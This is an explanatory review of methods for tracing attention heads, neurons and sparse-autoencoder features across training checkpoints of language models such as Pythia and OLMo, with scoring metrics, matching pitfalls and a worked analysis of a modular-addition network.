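# Tracking the early components of a neural network to the functions they later acquire

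## What is being tracked, and what would count as success

A neural network starts training as random numbers and develops parts that do recognisable jobs. In a language model, one part may copy repeated phrases while another responds to legal boilerplate. Most researchers who study these parts look at the finished network. Fewer have gone back to copies saved earlier in training to test whether anyone could have identified the part that would later do a given job and followed it forward from there.

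Pythia 1B is a language model with about a billion adjustable numbers. One of its components, head 4 of layer 4, copies from earlier text. If a text contains the words A B and later A again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to write B next. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured, as a ratio, how much more this head attends to the word it should copy than to other words. After the first training step the ratio was 1.0, the same as for a matrix of random numbers. It was 0.2 after about half a billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and still only 3.9 after 1.1 billion. By 6.3 billion tokens, 2% of the way through training, it had reached 172, and it ended at 182. At half a billion tokens, a person ranking the model's 128 heads by this ratio would have had no reason to choose this one. Some other measurement might have identified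 it, and other kinds of components might be identifiable sooner.

Tracking early components matters because behavioural tests can only find abilities that a model already shows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting when a model will learn a particular ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a few cases in which the machinery for an ability formed before the ability appeared. In such cases, monitoring the machinery could give earlier warning than a behavioural test.

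### The parts of a language model

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection. During training, the network guesses the next token of a text, and an algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. One round of changes is a training step. Papers measure training progress in both steps and tokens. In Pythia, each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 1,000 corresponds to about 2.1 billion tokens.

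Pythia and the other language models here are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in the text and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Attention heads and neurons do the adding. A head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A neuron computes a single number from the list at one position and adds to that list in proportion to the result. Pythia 1B has 16 layers with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons in each, for a total of 128 heads and 131,072 neurons.

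Heads and neurons are easy to count but awkward to interpret, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features: directions or patterns in the network's activity that respond to one recognisable property of the input. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite another network's activity as a sum of a few features out of many:

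activity ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

b is a constant, each a is the strength of one feature on the current token, and almost all the a's are zero. The SAEs in *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) have 64 times as many features as the activity has numbers, and only 32 can be active at once. A feature's firing pattern is the record of its strength across a large sample of text. Its decoder direction is the vector d, which it adds back whenever it is active.

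A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one function. The copying head, which researchers call an induction head, belongs to one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that an induction head is an ordinary attention head that has learned a particular mechanism. Another head, in a lower layer, first records at each token which token came before it. The induction head needs this record to find B, the token that followed A earlier, when A appears again.

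To test whether a component matters for a task, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove its contribution or replace it with an average, and measure how much worse the network does. The loss means little without a comparison, because removing almost any component can do damage. In Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing four induction heads from a model named OLMoE cut its accuracy at copying random tokens from 4.8% to zero. Removing four random heads from the same layers cut it to 1.3%. The induction heads do matter for copying, but less than the first result alone suggests.

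### Where the saved copies come from

This work requires checkpoints, the saved copies of a network's weights at particular moments of training. Companies rarely share them. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, and 154 checkpoints for each: the random starting point, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000, by which point the model has trained on about 300 billion tokens. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) looks for circuits at every one of these checkpoints.

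The other model families that recur in this research are OLMo and OLMoE, from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo has the ordinary "dense" design, which uses every weight to process every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) explain in *OLMoE* that each layer has 64 small blocks of neurons, called experts, and uses 8 of them for each token, so only 1.3 billion of the model's 6.9 billion weights are used at a time. They trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens and released a checkpoint every 5,000 steps.

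The gaps in these collections limit what researchers can observe. The first public checkpoint of OLMo's 1B model is at 2 billion tokens, and OLMoE's is at 20 billion. The Pythia head grew from nothing to nearly full strength by 6.3 billion tokens, so if an OLMoE head developed on the same schedule, nobody outside the Allen Institute can observe its development. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) follows a newer model, OLMo-2, through 45 checkpoints, the first at 84 billion tokens.

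Most of these models also exist as a single training run. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra says that small events early in training can push a model in a direction from which it never recovers. With only one run, researchers cannot tell such accidents from patterns that would recur in other runs. The 410-million-weight Pythia model is an exception. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) could compare ten runs of it with different random seeds.

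### What "early" and "the same" mean

"Early" can mean early in training, when the weights have had few updates, or low in the network, in the layers nearest the input, which run first whenever the model processes a text. The induction head depends on a head in a lower layer, so the lower head runs first in each calculation, but either one could have formed first during training. Lower layers don't reliably develop first. In OLMo 1B, Xu looked for attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. One had appeared in layer 4 by 10 billion training tokens, while layer 2 had none until the checkpoint at 264 billion.

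An SAE has its own training run, separate from that of the language model it is applied to. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, predicts the fate of features from an early point in the SAE's training. The language model is already fully trained and stays frozen throughout.

A component can stay "the same" in three ways, and a claim that it persisted ought to specify which.

The component being tracked can be the same unit throughout training, such as an attention head or a neuron. Head 4 of layer 4 keeps its position at every checkpoint because training changes only its weights. This makes heads and neurons easy to follow, but a unit's position doesn't show what it is doing. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features have no fixed position, because SAEs trained on two different checkpoints number their features independently. Researchers have to match these features by some measure of similarity.

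A component can keep the same firing pattern, responding to the same inputs as before. Stecher and colleagues use this pattern to identify features across checkpoints. They track the decoder direction separately, since a feature may keep responding to the same text while its effect on the rest of the network changes.

Or it can do the same causal work, which only an intervention can establish. Yao and colleagues give this an exact form for subject-verb agreement. Given "The key to the cabinet", a model should prefer "is" to "are", and the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the agreement gap. A component's necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when its average activity replaces its real activity:

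necessity = (gap before − gap after) / gap before

To test sufficiency, they keep the singular sentence but give the component the activity it would have had for "The keys to the cabinet". They then measure how far the model's preference shifts towards "are", as a share of the shift that changing the noun itself would cause. A score near 1 on both tests means that the component carries nearly all the information about grammatical number.

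The three kinds of sameness do not always occur together. Xu found a head in OLMoE that completely lost its copying pattern, yet removing it still hurt copying. In Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues found that agreement stayed reliable while the heads responsible for it changed. A striking firing pattern may also matter little to performance. Saphra's example in Quanta Magazine is a neuron in an image classifier that responds strongly to cats and to no other class. Networks that researchers prevented from developing such neurons performed better.

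### Tracing backward and tracing forward

The easy way to study a component's history is to start with the components that do the job in the finished model and look up what each was doing at earlier checkpoints. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) does this in part, following the twelve strongest final induction heads of each of its larger models back through training. Most of them descend from heads that were already strong early on. This is good evidence about where successful heads come from, but poor evidence that a strong early head will succeed, because a list of final heads leaves out every early head that faded.

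Tracing forward means examining all the components at each checkpoint, regardless of how they ended up. Xu did this for Pythia 1B and found that, at 6.3 billion tokens, head 7 of layer 5 scored 164, close to the 172 of head 4 of layer 4. An observer at that checkpoint would have had little reason to prefer either head, but the score of head 7 later fell to the edge of the cutoff. A chart of only the final heads would show a clean rise without revealing that another head had once scored nearly as high.

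The method of measurement can also hide failures. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits a single set of features to many checkpoints of Pythia-1B. When these include checkpoints from near the random start, 24.1% of the features peak early and then decay, compared with 0.02% when those checkpoints are left out. The model is identical in both cases, so a study can miss short-lived features simply because it leaves out the period when they were active.

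### Scoring a prediction

Suppose we identify heads A and B at an early checkpoint, and the heads performing the function at the end of training are A and C. Recall is the share of the final set that is also in the early set, which is one of two heads, or one half. Precision is the share of the early set that is also in the final set, here again one half. Jaccard overlap is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Only A is in both, and A, B and C are each in at least one, so the overlap is one third.

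Recall alone can make a method look better than it is, since an early set that included every head would have perfect recall. Xu's figures for Pythia 1B imply that five heads passed the copying test at 6.3 billion tokens, and that two of these are among the three that pass it at the end. Recall is two thirds, but precision is two fifths and Jaccard overlap is one third. The 40% precision is still far better than chance, since only three of the 128 heads are in the final set and a random pick would be right 2.3% of the time.

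Some methods score every component instead of selecting some and rejecting the rest. Rank correlation then compares the early order with the final one. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Yang ranked SAE features by how consistently each responds to a single part of speech, once at 5% of the SAE's training and again at the end, and found a correlation of 0.41. The early order partly predicts the final one, but many features change rank.

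AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, suits cases where the outcome is yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen component that succeeded has a higher early score than a randomly chosen one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. Stecher and colleagues used firing patterns at step 1,000 to predict which features of Pythia-160M would persist through most of training. Their AUC was 0.80, which means that if you pair a feature that persisted with one that did not, the predictor ranks the feature that persisted higher four times out of five.

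An AUC of 0.80 is less useful than it sounds for identifying the persistent features, because only 37 of the roughly 3,000 candidates (1.2%) were persistent. At that AUC, an average of about a fifth of the other candidates, or 600, rank above a given persistent feature. Four of the predictor's top 37 candidates were persistent, a precision of 10.8%, which is about nine times what chance would give.

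To make a forecast, researchers would also have to fix the rule, the cutoff and the checkpoint before anyone had seen how the run ended. Stecher and colleagues fitted their predictor to features whose fate they already knew and tested it on other features of the same network. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective in this way, because researchers study the finished mechanism, work out what its precursor would look like, and then find the precursor in old checkpoints.

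## How a component is followed from one checkpoint to the next

To follow a component from one checkpoint to the next, researchers need a rule for finding it again and a way to score what it does there. Scoring is the hard part for heads and neurons, while most of the work for SAE features is in finding them again.

### Scoring the same head at every checkpoint

The ratio that rose from 1.0 to 182 in Pythia 1B is the head's selectivity. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* defines it as

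selectivity = (attention to the target positions) / (1 / (T − k))

where T is the number of tokens in the text and k the number of target positions. The denominator is what one position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. To measure copying, Xu feeds the model 2,000 texts of 256 random tokens, each with a pair A B somewhere inside and a second A at the end. A head that ignores the pattern scores about 1, and a head that puts two thirds of its attention on B scores about 170. For other jobs the target changes, for example to the previous token or the first one.

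No head could score above 255 on these texts by this formula, yet the same paper reports scores between one million and ten million for some previous-token heads. Such scores are possible only if the denominator is the head's actual attention to other positions, which can be close to zero. The ratio is therefore safer for ranking heads than for judging how much stronger one is than another.

Xu turns scores into a list of heads using cutoffs of 50 for induction heads, 100 for previous-token heads and 30 for assigning a head to any class. The cutoff of 50 came from Pythia 410M, where removing every head above it brought copying accuracy to zero. In OLMoE it selects four heads, which account for the whole effect of ablation. In Pythia 1B it selects three heads, which account for 94% of the effect, while a cutoff of 30 selects six. A head whose score fluctuates around 50 will seem to leave and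 rejoin the circuit, though little about it has changed.

Selectivity also requires a target that somebody has already thought of. The participation ratio (PR) does without one. Xu collects a head's output on all 2,000 texts into a matrix and computes its singular values σ, which give the size of the output along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

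PR = exp(H(p))

PR is 1 if the head's output always lies along one direction, 8 if it is spread evenly over eight directions, and 1.4 if it is split 90–10 between two. A high PR means that the output varies with the text in many ways.

It doesn't mean that the head has learned anything. Heads in the lowest layer of Pythia models start near 60, because untrained attention spreads over every position, and later fall to between 2 and 30. For this reason Xu ranks heads by a sum over the whole of training:

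I = Σₜ max(PRₜ − 1, 0) × Δlog(tokensₜ)

The ranking favours heads that keep a high PR over heads that only start with one. Taking the logarithm of the token count gives early training a lot of weight, since going from 1 to 2 billion tokens counts as much as going from 100 to 200 billion. In models with about a billion weights, the highest-ranked heads are still mostly general-purpose heads in the two lowest layers, ahead of the heads that copy.

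Tracking a head by its number works only within one training run. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random seeds. All six models learned the same retrieval task, but each used different heads to perform it.

### Matching features between separate SAEs

Stecher and colleagues train a new SAE for each checkpoint and layer they study, then run all of them on the same 20,000 token positions. They record how strongly each feature activates at each position and measure the similarity of two features by the correlation between their activations. The Hungarian assignment algorithm then pairs features from one checkpoint with those from the next, one to one, to give the highest total correlation. Pairs with a correlation below 0.5 do not count as matches. A feature counts as dead if it has no match at the next checkpoint, and as newly born if it has none at the previous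 one. An unbroken chain of matches is called a lineage.

A small invented case shows how much depends on the pairing rule. Features A and B come from the earlier checkpoint, X and Y from the later one, and the correlations are:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Hungarian assignment pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total correlation of 1.5. Both pairs exceed 0.5, so both features survive. Matching the closest pair first would instead pair A with X, leaving B and Y with a correlation of 0.1, which would be recorded as one death and one birth. Turnover is therefore zero under Hungarian assignment and one half under closest-pair matching. Hungarian assignment can inflate agreement because it rejects good individual matches whenever doing so raises the total. With thousands of features, there are so many possible pairings that it will find one with high agreement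 even where few features truly correspond.

The cutoff causes errors in both directions. A feature counts as surviving if the correlation is 0.51, but at 0.49 the method records one feature dying and another being born, which is false turnover if the feature has barely changed. A cutoff of 0.5 is also lenient, since at that level one firing pattern accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. If two successive matches are both exactly 0.5, the correlation between the first and third features can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, so a lineage can drift a long way without a break. Stecher and colleagues guard against this for their persistent features by also comparing each checkpoint's firing pattern directly with the final one.

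### Turnover in a model that has not changed

A more basic problem is that training an SAE twice on the same data does not produce the same set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activity and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one block of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They found the same instability in three language models, on two datasets and with several SAE designs. It was worse for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero, than for an older design that penalises feature activity.

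Matches between SAEs also depend on how many features each SAE allows to be active at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares SAEs with equal numbers of features but different limits, all trained on data from Google's Gemini. It counts two features as a match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When the limit rose from 32 to 128, 76% of the features in a 512-feature SAE had a match, as did 72% in a 4,096-feature SAE. When the limit rose from 64 to 128 in a 32,768-feature SAE, only 50% did. If these SAEs had come from two checkpoints, a careless reader could have concluded that training had replaced half of the features.

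Measuring one checkpoint twice shows how much of the apparent change between checkpoints could be noise. For example, two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds might share 60% of their features, while SAEs from two successive checkpoints share 54%. Between the successive checkpoints, 46% of features have no match, but 40% would have had none even without further training. The share of matched features has fallen by only a tenth, from 60% to 54%. Neurons can be checked the same way, by ranking them on two different samples of text at a single checkpoint and comparing the top of each list.

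Stecher and colleagues used TopK SAEs, the more seed-dependent type, and trained each one on only 256,000 samples (4,000 batches of 64). As checks, they repeated the work with independently initialised SAEs and with more training. Any count of components that appear or disappear is still an upper estimate with such a method unless the repeat measurement is subtracted.

Seed noise affects some features more than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the next token. The unstable ones individually had little effect, and most of them responded to rare surface details of the text.

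These unstable features still carry some signal. In an artificial dataset where Gerasimov and colleagues knew the true features, SAEs trained from different seeds learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them up differently. If a network stores something on a plane, for example, many different pairs of vectors in that plane can describe it, and SAEs from different seeds may learn different pairs. The individual features then fail to match even though the plane is the same, so a study of weak features would do better to track the plane.

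### Carrying one SAE forward

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Yang Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, which reduces seed noise by starting each checkpoint's SAE from the finished SAE of the previous checkpoint. Feature 5,464, for example, keeps that number throughout, so it doesn't have to be matched from one checkpoint to the next.

The method also takes little compute. In an example on a 410-million-weight Pythia model, the SAE for the random starting point trains on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. On that schedule, 57 SAEs use about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17 billion if each were trained from scratch.

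Xu and colleagues justify the inheritance with a continuity argument. If the gradient has length at most G, and each unit of change in the weights changes the activity by at most L, then a training step with learning rate η changes the activity by at most ηLG, so the old SAE nearly fits the new activity when the learning rate is small. But the argument applies to a single step, and most Pythia checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, which makes the bound a thousand times larger. Xu and colleagues list this gap as one reason the earliest features cannot be strictly tracked.

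Another reason is that a feature can keep its number and change its meaning. One feature responded at the start to the word "firm" in every sense, from "hold firm" to "landscape design firm". By the end of training only the companies were left among its strongest examples. Other numbers move to unrelated words altogether. To give a more objective account than reading examples, Xu and colleagues define a progress measure:

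M(t) = (average similarity among a feature's own examples) − (average similarity among random examples)

The measure is based on how similar the model's activity is, at checkpoint t, across the examples that activate the feature most strongly at the end of training. This traces backward from the finished feature, so it can't count features that failed. It can also give false readings. In one small GPT-2-style model, nearly all activity pointed in the same direction early in training, so the similarity of random examples rose towards 1 and the measure fell towards zero for every feature at once. Tracking became unstable around that point.

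Inheritance may also make features look more persistent than they are. If several sets of features describe the activity equally well, an SAE that starts from the old set is likely to keep it. Xu and colleagues tested a related concern, that early features might use up the available capacity, by running the procedure backward from the final checkpoint. The overall course of feature formation looked the same. This supports the general trends but does not show that feature 5,464 in the forward series corresponds to any one feature in the backward series.

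### One set of features for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids both matching and inheritance by learning all the checkpoints together. It is an SAE that reads the activity of several checkpoints on the same token and computes one shared list of feature strengths, from which it reconstructs each checkpoint's activity separately:

f(x) = σ(Σ꜀ E꜀a꜀(x) + b)

â꜀(x) = D꜀f(x) + b꜀

a꜀ is the activity at checkpoint c, E꜀ and D꜀ are that checkpoint's encoder and decoder matrices, and σ sets weak values to zero. Each feature has a single strength f across all checkpoints but a separate decoder direction for each one. Training penalises the strength multiplied by the length of the decoder direction, so the direction shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help. Its length at each checkpoint therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

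In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. To test whether the length of a feature's decoder direction measures the feature's presence at a checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier at each checkpoint to tell from the model's activity whether the feature was on. The longer the decoder direction, the smaller the classifier's error tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.867. The crosscoders also reconstructed each checkpoint's activity about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone.

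Two unrelated features could in principle share one slot. Ge and colleagues argue that training works against this, because both features would then fire whenever either was needed, making the reconstruction less accurate. In rare cases they found the opposite problem, where very active features split into several near-copies. Memory and computation are a bigger obstacle, because both grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

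Because the strength is shared, a crosscoder gives a feature almost the same firing pattern at every checkpoint. It can show the feature getting stronger, getting weaker or turning to a new direction, but not gradually changing what it responds to. The "firm" feature would probably appear as one feature that fades and another that grows. A crosscoder is therefore good for dating when a fixed pattern became available to the model, but poorly suited to testing whether firing patterns are stable.

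Presence is not importance, and Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, add a measure of when a feature matters for a task. They use pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion weights, choosing moments when grammatical accuracy or the model's activity changed sharply. For a sentence with a correct and a wrong next word, they define

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct)

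The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is m after setting the feature to zero, minus m before. A positive value means that the feature was helping. The relative indirect effect for two checkpoints is

RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A value near 0 means the feature matters only at the earlier checkpoint, a value near 1 means it matters only at the later one, and 0.5 means it matters equally at both. With three checkpoints, each gets a share of the total. In Pythia 1B, a feature that detects plural nouns for people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it hardly mattered at the first checkpoint and mattered most at the second.

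The ratio leaves out both the size and the sign of the effects. Effects of 0.001 and 0.003 give the same 0.75 as effects of 0.1 and 0.3, which is why Bayazit and colleagues first select the features with the largest effects. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores 0.5, the same as a feature whose effect never changed. Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects with integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of m at several points between the feature's real value and zero, instead of removing every feature in turn. They acknowledge that this doesn't strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

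The crosscoders were usable even for early checkpoints. Replacing the model's real activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction mostly raised the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, the increase reached about 0.35, and more of the crosscoder's features never fired. The choice of checkpoints also affects the result, because a crosscoder on three checkpoints cannot detect anything that appeared and disappeared between them.

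### Building sparse units into the model

All these complications arise because the features belong to a second network. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) instead build a language model whose own units are sparse. In all but the last two layers, the model keeps only the 64 largest of its 1,024 or 2,048 activity values at each token and sets the rest to zero. Each unit then tends to respond to a narrow set of words, and it has the same number at every checkpoint and in every layer. Unit 894, for example, responds to "work". It did so only in the lower layers for the first thousand steps, and later in nearly all layers.

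The loss in performance is considerable. For the largest model, perplexity (roughly, the number of words the model is choosing between) rose from 9.33 to 11.63. The results also include a fall from 64% to 33% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, mostly multiple choice with four options, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the effect on performance as small. A model that answers near chance lacks something the ordinary model learned, so its units may have a different history.

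The gradual introduction of sparsity is a further problem for studying early training. Sudden sparsity makes these models hard to train, so it increases gradually over the first 20% of steps (4,000 of 20,000). The model was therefore still largely dense throughout the first thousand steps of unit 894. The method also doesn't help with models that already exist.

### Measuring a head's complexity

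The refined local learning coefficient asks a different question of a head: how precisely do its weights have to be set? It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many settings of the weights do equally well. Hold the rest of the network fixed and let V(ε) be the volume of settings of one head's weights, near the current ones, that change the loss by less than ε. The coefficient describes how quickly this volume shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter:

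λ = −lim log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)] as ε → 0

If the loss over two weights is shaped like a round bowl, halving ε halves the area at the bottom, so λ is 1. If one of the weights doesn't affect the loss, λ is ½. A higher λ means that more of the head's weights need exact settings, and the head is more complex in this sense.

Nobody can compute the volume for a real transformer. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ by taking noisy training steps that stay close to the current weights and measuring how far the loss rises on average. They can also measure the loss on a particular kind of text. In a two-layer transformer with 16 heads, two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text but different coefficients on code. Removing each head confirmed that the one with the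 higher coefficient on code contributed more to predicting punctuation and special characters.

The method produces a curve for each head over training. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape with a clustering algorithm, and the groups matched the heads' functional types. But the curves start out similar and diverge later, and the clustering used whole curves, so this result does not yet show that a head's function can be predicted early in training. The estimate also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee that the estimated values are accurate for transformers, but they have reason to think the order of the heads is right.

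### Checking the scores against ablation

Selectivity and PR take little compute because they only require observing the network. Testing whether they track causal work requires ablation with controls. A matched-random control removes the same number of other heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* takes these from the same layers, matching the number in each layer, because some layers affect the output much more than others. It also removes every head in those layers to find the most damage that removing any subset of them could be expected to do.

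Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, draws five random sets for each candidate and reports

z = (damage from the candidate − average damage from the controls) / (standard deviation of the controls)

A large z can come from a large effect or from controls that happen to agree. In OLMo 1B, removing a group of five heads raised the loss on random tokens by 1.85, but z was only 1.8. Removing ten heads raised the loss on natural text by less, 1.44, but z was 36 because the random sets in that test all had similar, small effects. There are also only five controls, so a candidate no different from them would still do the most damage one time in six.

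The choice of outcome measure matters as much as the choice of controls. Removing nine heads from Pythia 1B lowered accuracy from 28% to 21% and reduced the model's raw score for the correct token by 3 points, a drop 52 standard deviations larger than under the controls. But loss on natural text rose by only 0.05, so measuring loss alone would have made these heads look almost unnecessary.

Xu had found these groups with a third signal that takes little compute, clustering heads that focus their attention on the same inputs. In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, removing any of the four groups tested did more damage than removing the controls, though one group was too diffuse to count as a circuit. In OLMoE, once Xu had sorted the texts by which experts the model used, the clusters matched the heads' known types better than chance by three standard deviations. But the 22 heads in the resulting group,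 though they acted together, weren't doing useful work, because removing them improved the loss by 0.65 on the texts where the group had appeared and by even more on the others.

The test that bears most directly on tracking runs through training. Xu took the heads that belong to a class at the end, went back to earlier checkpoints, and measured selectivity, PR and the damage from removing them. In these selected results, a positive z for loss and a negative z for accuracy both mean harm:

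| Model and training tokens | Final role of the heads | Selectivity | PR | z, loss | z, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 0.5 billion | attention sinks | 1.0 | 10.5 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| Pythia 1B, 1 billion | previous-token | 74 | 32 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia 1B, 2 billion | attention sinks | 3.1 | 12.2 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| OLMo 1B, 2 billion | attention sinks | 0.6 | 11.4 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
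| OLMoE, 20 billion | attention sinks | 4.6 | 54.5 | +2.4 | −8.4 |
| OLMoE, 419 billion | attention sinks | 29.6 | 37.9 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 838 billion | attention sinks | 187 | 31.7 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

The future attention sinks of OLMo 1B already mattered at 2 billion tokens, when they did not yet attend especially to the first token. In OLMoE, selectivity rose sixfold between 419 and 838 billion tokens, while the damage from removal stayed about the same. In Pythia 1B, by contrast, the previous-token heads had a sharp attention pattern and a high PR at 1 billion tokens, but removing them did no harm. Neither score would have shown which heads the model relied on at the time.

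Xu describes the OLMo result as function before form, which goes a little further than the evidence. The ablation measures damage to overall next-token prediction, so it shows that these heads were useful before they became sinks, but they may have been useful in a different way. The OLMo result also rests on accuracy alone, since the loss barely changed. Xu sets the heads' output to zero instead of replacing it with its average, which can exaggerate the damage because the rest of the network has never operated without that output.

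The opposite result, a clear pattern with no function, comes from a single class of heads, the previous-token heads, at one checkpoint of one model, Pythia 1B. Xu does not claim to know the cause, but the timing suggests a possible one. At that checkpoint, after 1 billion tokens, the model's main induction head, which depends on previous-token heads, had hardly begun to form. The previous-token heads may have been writing information that nothing in the network could use yet.

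## How starting weights decide what a unit becomes in small networks

In some small networks, researchers can calculate from the random starting weights what a unit will become, instead of looking for early signs of it. These calculations also show which measurements would predict what a unit will become.

If two neurons in the same layer start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they produce the same output for every input. Each training step then changes both in the same way, so they stay identical throughout training. Randomizing the order of examples makes no difference, because both neurons still see the same examples. They can acquire different functions only if something makes them differ, which researchers call symmetry breaking. Random starting weights usually do this, but so can noise that affects each unit separately, such as dropout, which switches off random units during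 training.

Units that are not exact copies can still look alike for a long time. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studied a single attention layer that has to find one informative token among ten. That token's signal has a constant part and a part whose sign flips at random from sequence to sequence. Two heads with random starting weights both turned towards the constant part by a training time of about 1, but they began to separate along the flipping part only at about 10.

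The delay occurs because the initial difference between the heads is small. With 10,000 dimensions, a random head's alignment with any given direction is about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, and the gap between the heads has to grow from there. The delay increases with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. It also varied between runs, and the theoretical curves matched a simulation only when Sagitova and colleagues used that run's actual starting alignments. At five units, the two heads would have looked identical, even though their starting weights already contained the difference that later separated them.

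### A network that learns to add

The most complete calculation concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. For example, (15 + 12) mod 23 is 4. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers from 0 to 22. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one per number, and 23 output weights, one per possible answer. For each pair, the neuron adds its input weights for the two numbers and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. It then multiplies the result by each output weight and adds each product to the corresponding answer's score.

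Both lists of weights start out random. By the end of training, each has become a cosine wave:

input weight for j = α cos(2πkj/p + φ)

output weight for j = β cos(2πkj/p + ψ)

α and β are the sizes of the two waves, and φ and ψ are their phases, which say where each wave begins. The frequency k is the number of complete waves across the 23 numbers. Another way to picture it is to place the numbers on a circle, moving k/23 of a turn from each number to the next. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the circle takes care of the wrapping. Frequencies k and 23 − k describe the same circle, which leaves 11 distinct frequencies.

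All 512 neurons ended with a single frequency each, and in every one the output phase ψ was twice the input phase φ. The reason is easiest to see if the neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. If a and b are the angles of x and y, then

[cos(a + φ) + cos(b + φ)]² = 2 cos²((a − b)/2) × [1 + cos(a + b + 2φ)]

The last term is a wave in the sum x + y with phase 2φ, so output weights with that phase favour the correct answer. He and colleagues checked that squaring is a fair substitute for ReLU by swapping the activation function after training. With squaring or the absolute value, the network still answered every pair correctly. With x or x³, which lack the symmetric part that ReLU shares with squaring, accuracy fell to about 4%, the chance level.

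A single neuron also adds errors to the scores of wrong answers, and the network needs many neurons with different phases and frequencies to cancel these errors. He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons by hand and found that the loss was 1.64 when all the neurons used one frequency and almost zero when they used all 11.

### Why one frequency takes over a neuron

Any list of 23 numbers can be written exactly as a constant plus 11 waves, one for each frequency. A neuron with random weights therefore starts as a mixture of all 11, each with its own α, β and phases. The key quantity is the misalignment Δ = 2φ − ψ, which is zero in a finished neuron.

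If the starting weights are small enough, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability whatever its neurons do, so no neuron affects the training of another. With squaring, the frequencies within a neuron don't affect each other either. Each one follows its own equations:

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos Δ

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos Δ

dΔ/dt ≈ −p(4β + α²/β) sin Δ

He et al. print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but their separate equations for the two phases give a plus sign. The first two equations imply that a frequency grows faster the larger it already is, as long as its misalignment is less than a quarter turn. The third implies that the misalignment shrinks towards zero.

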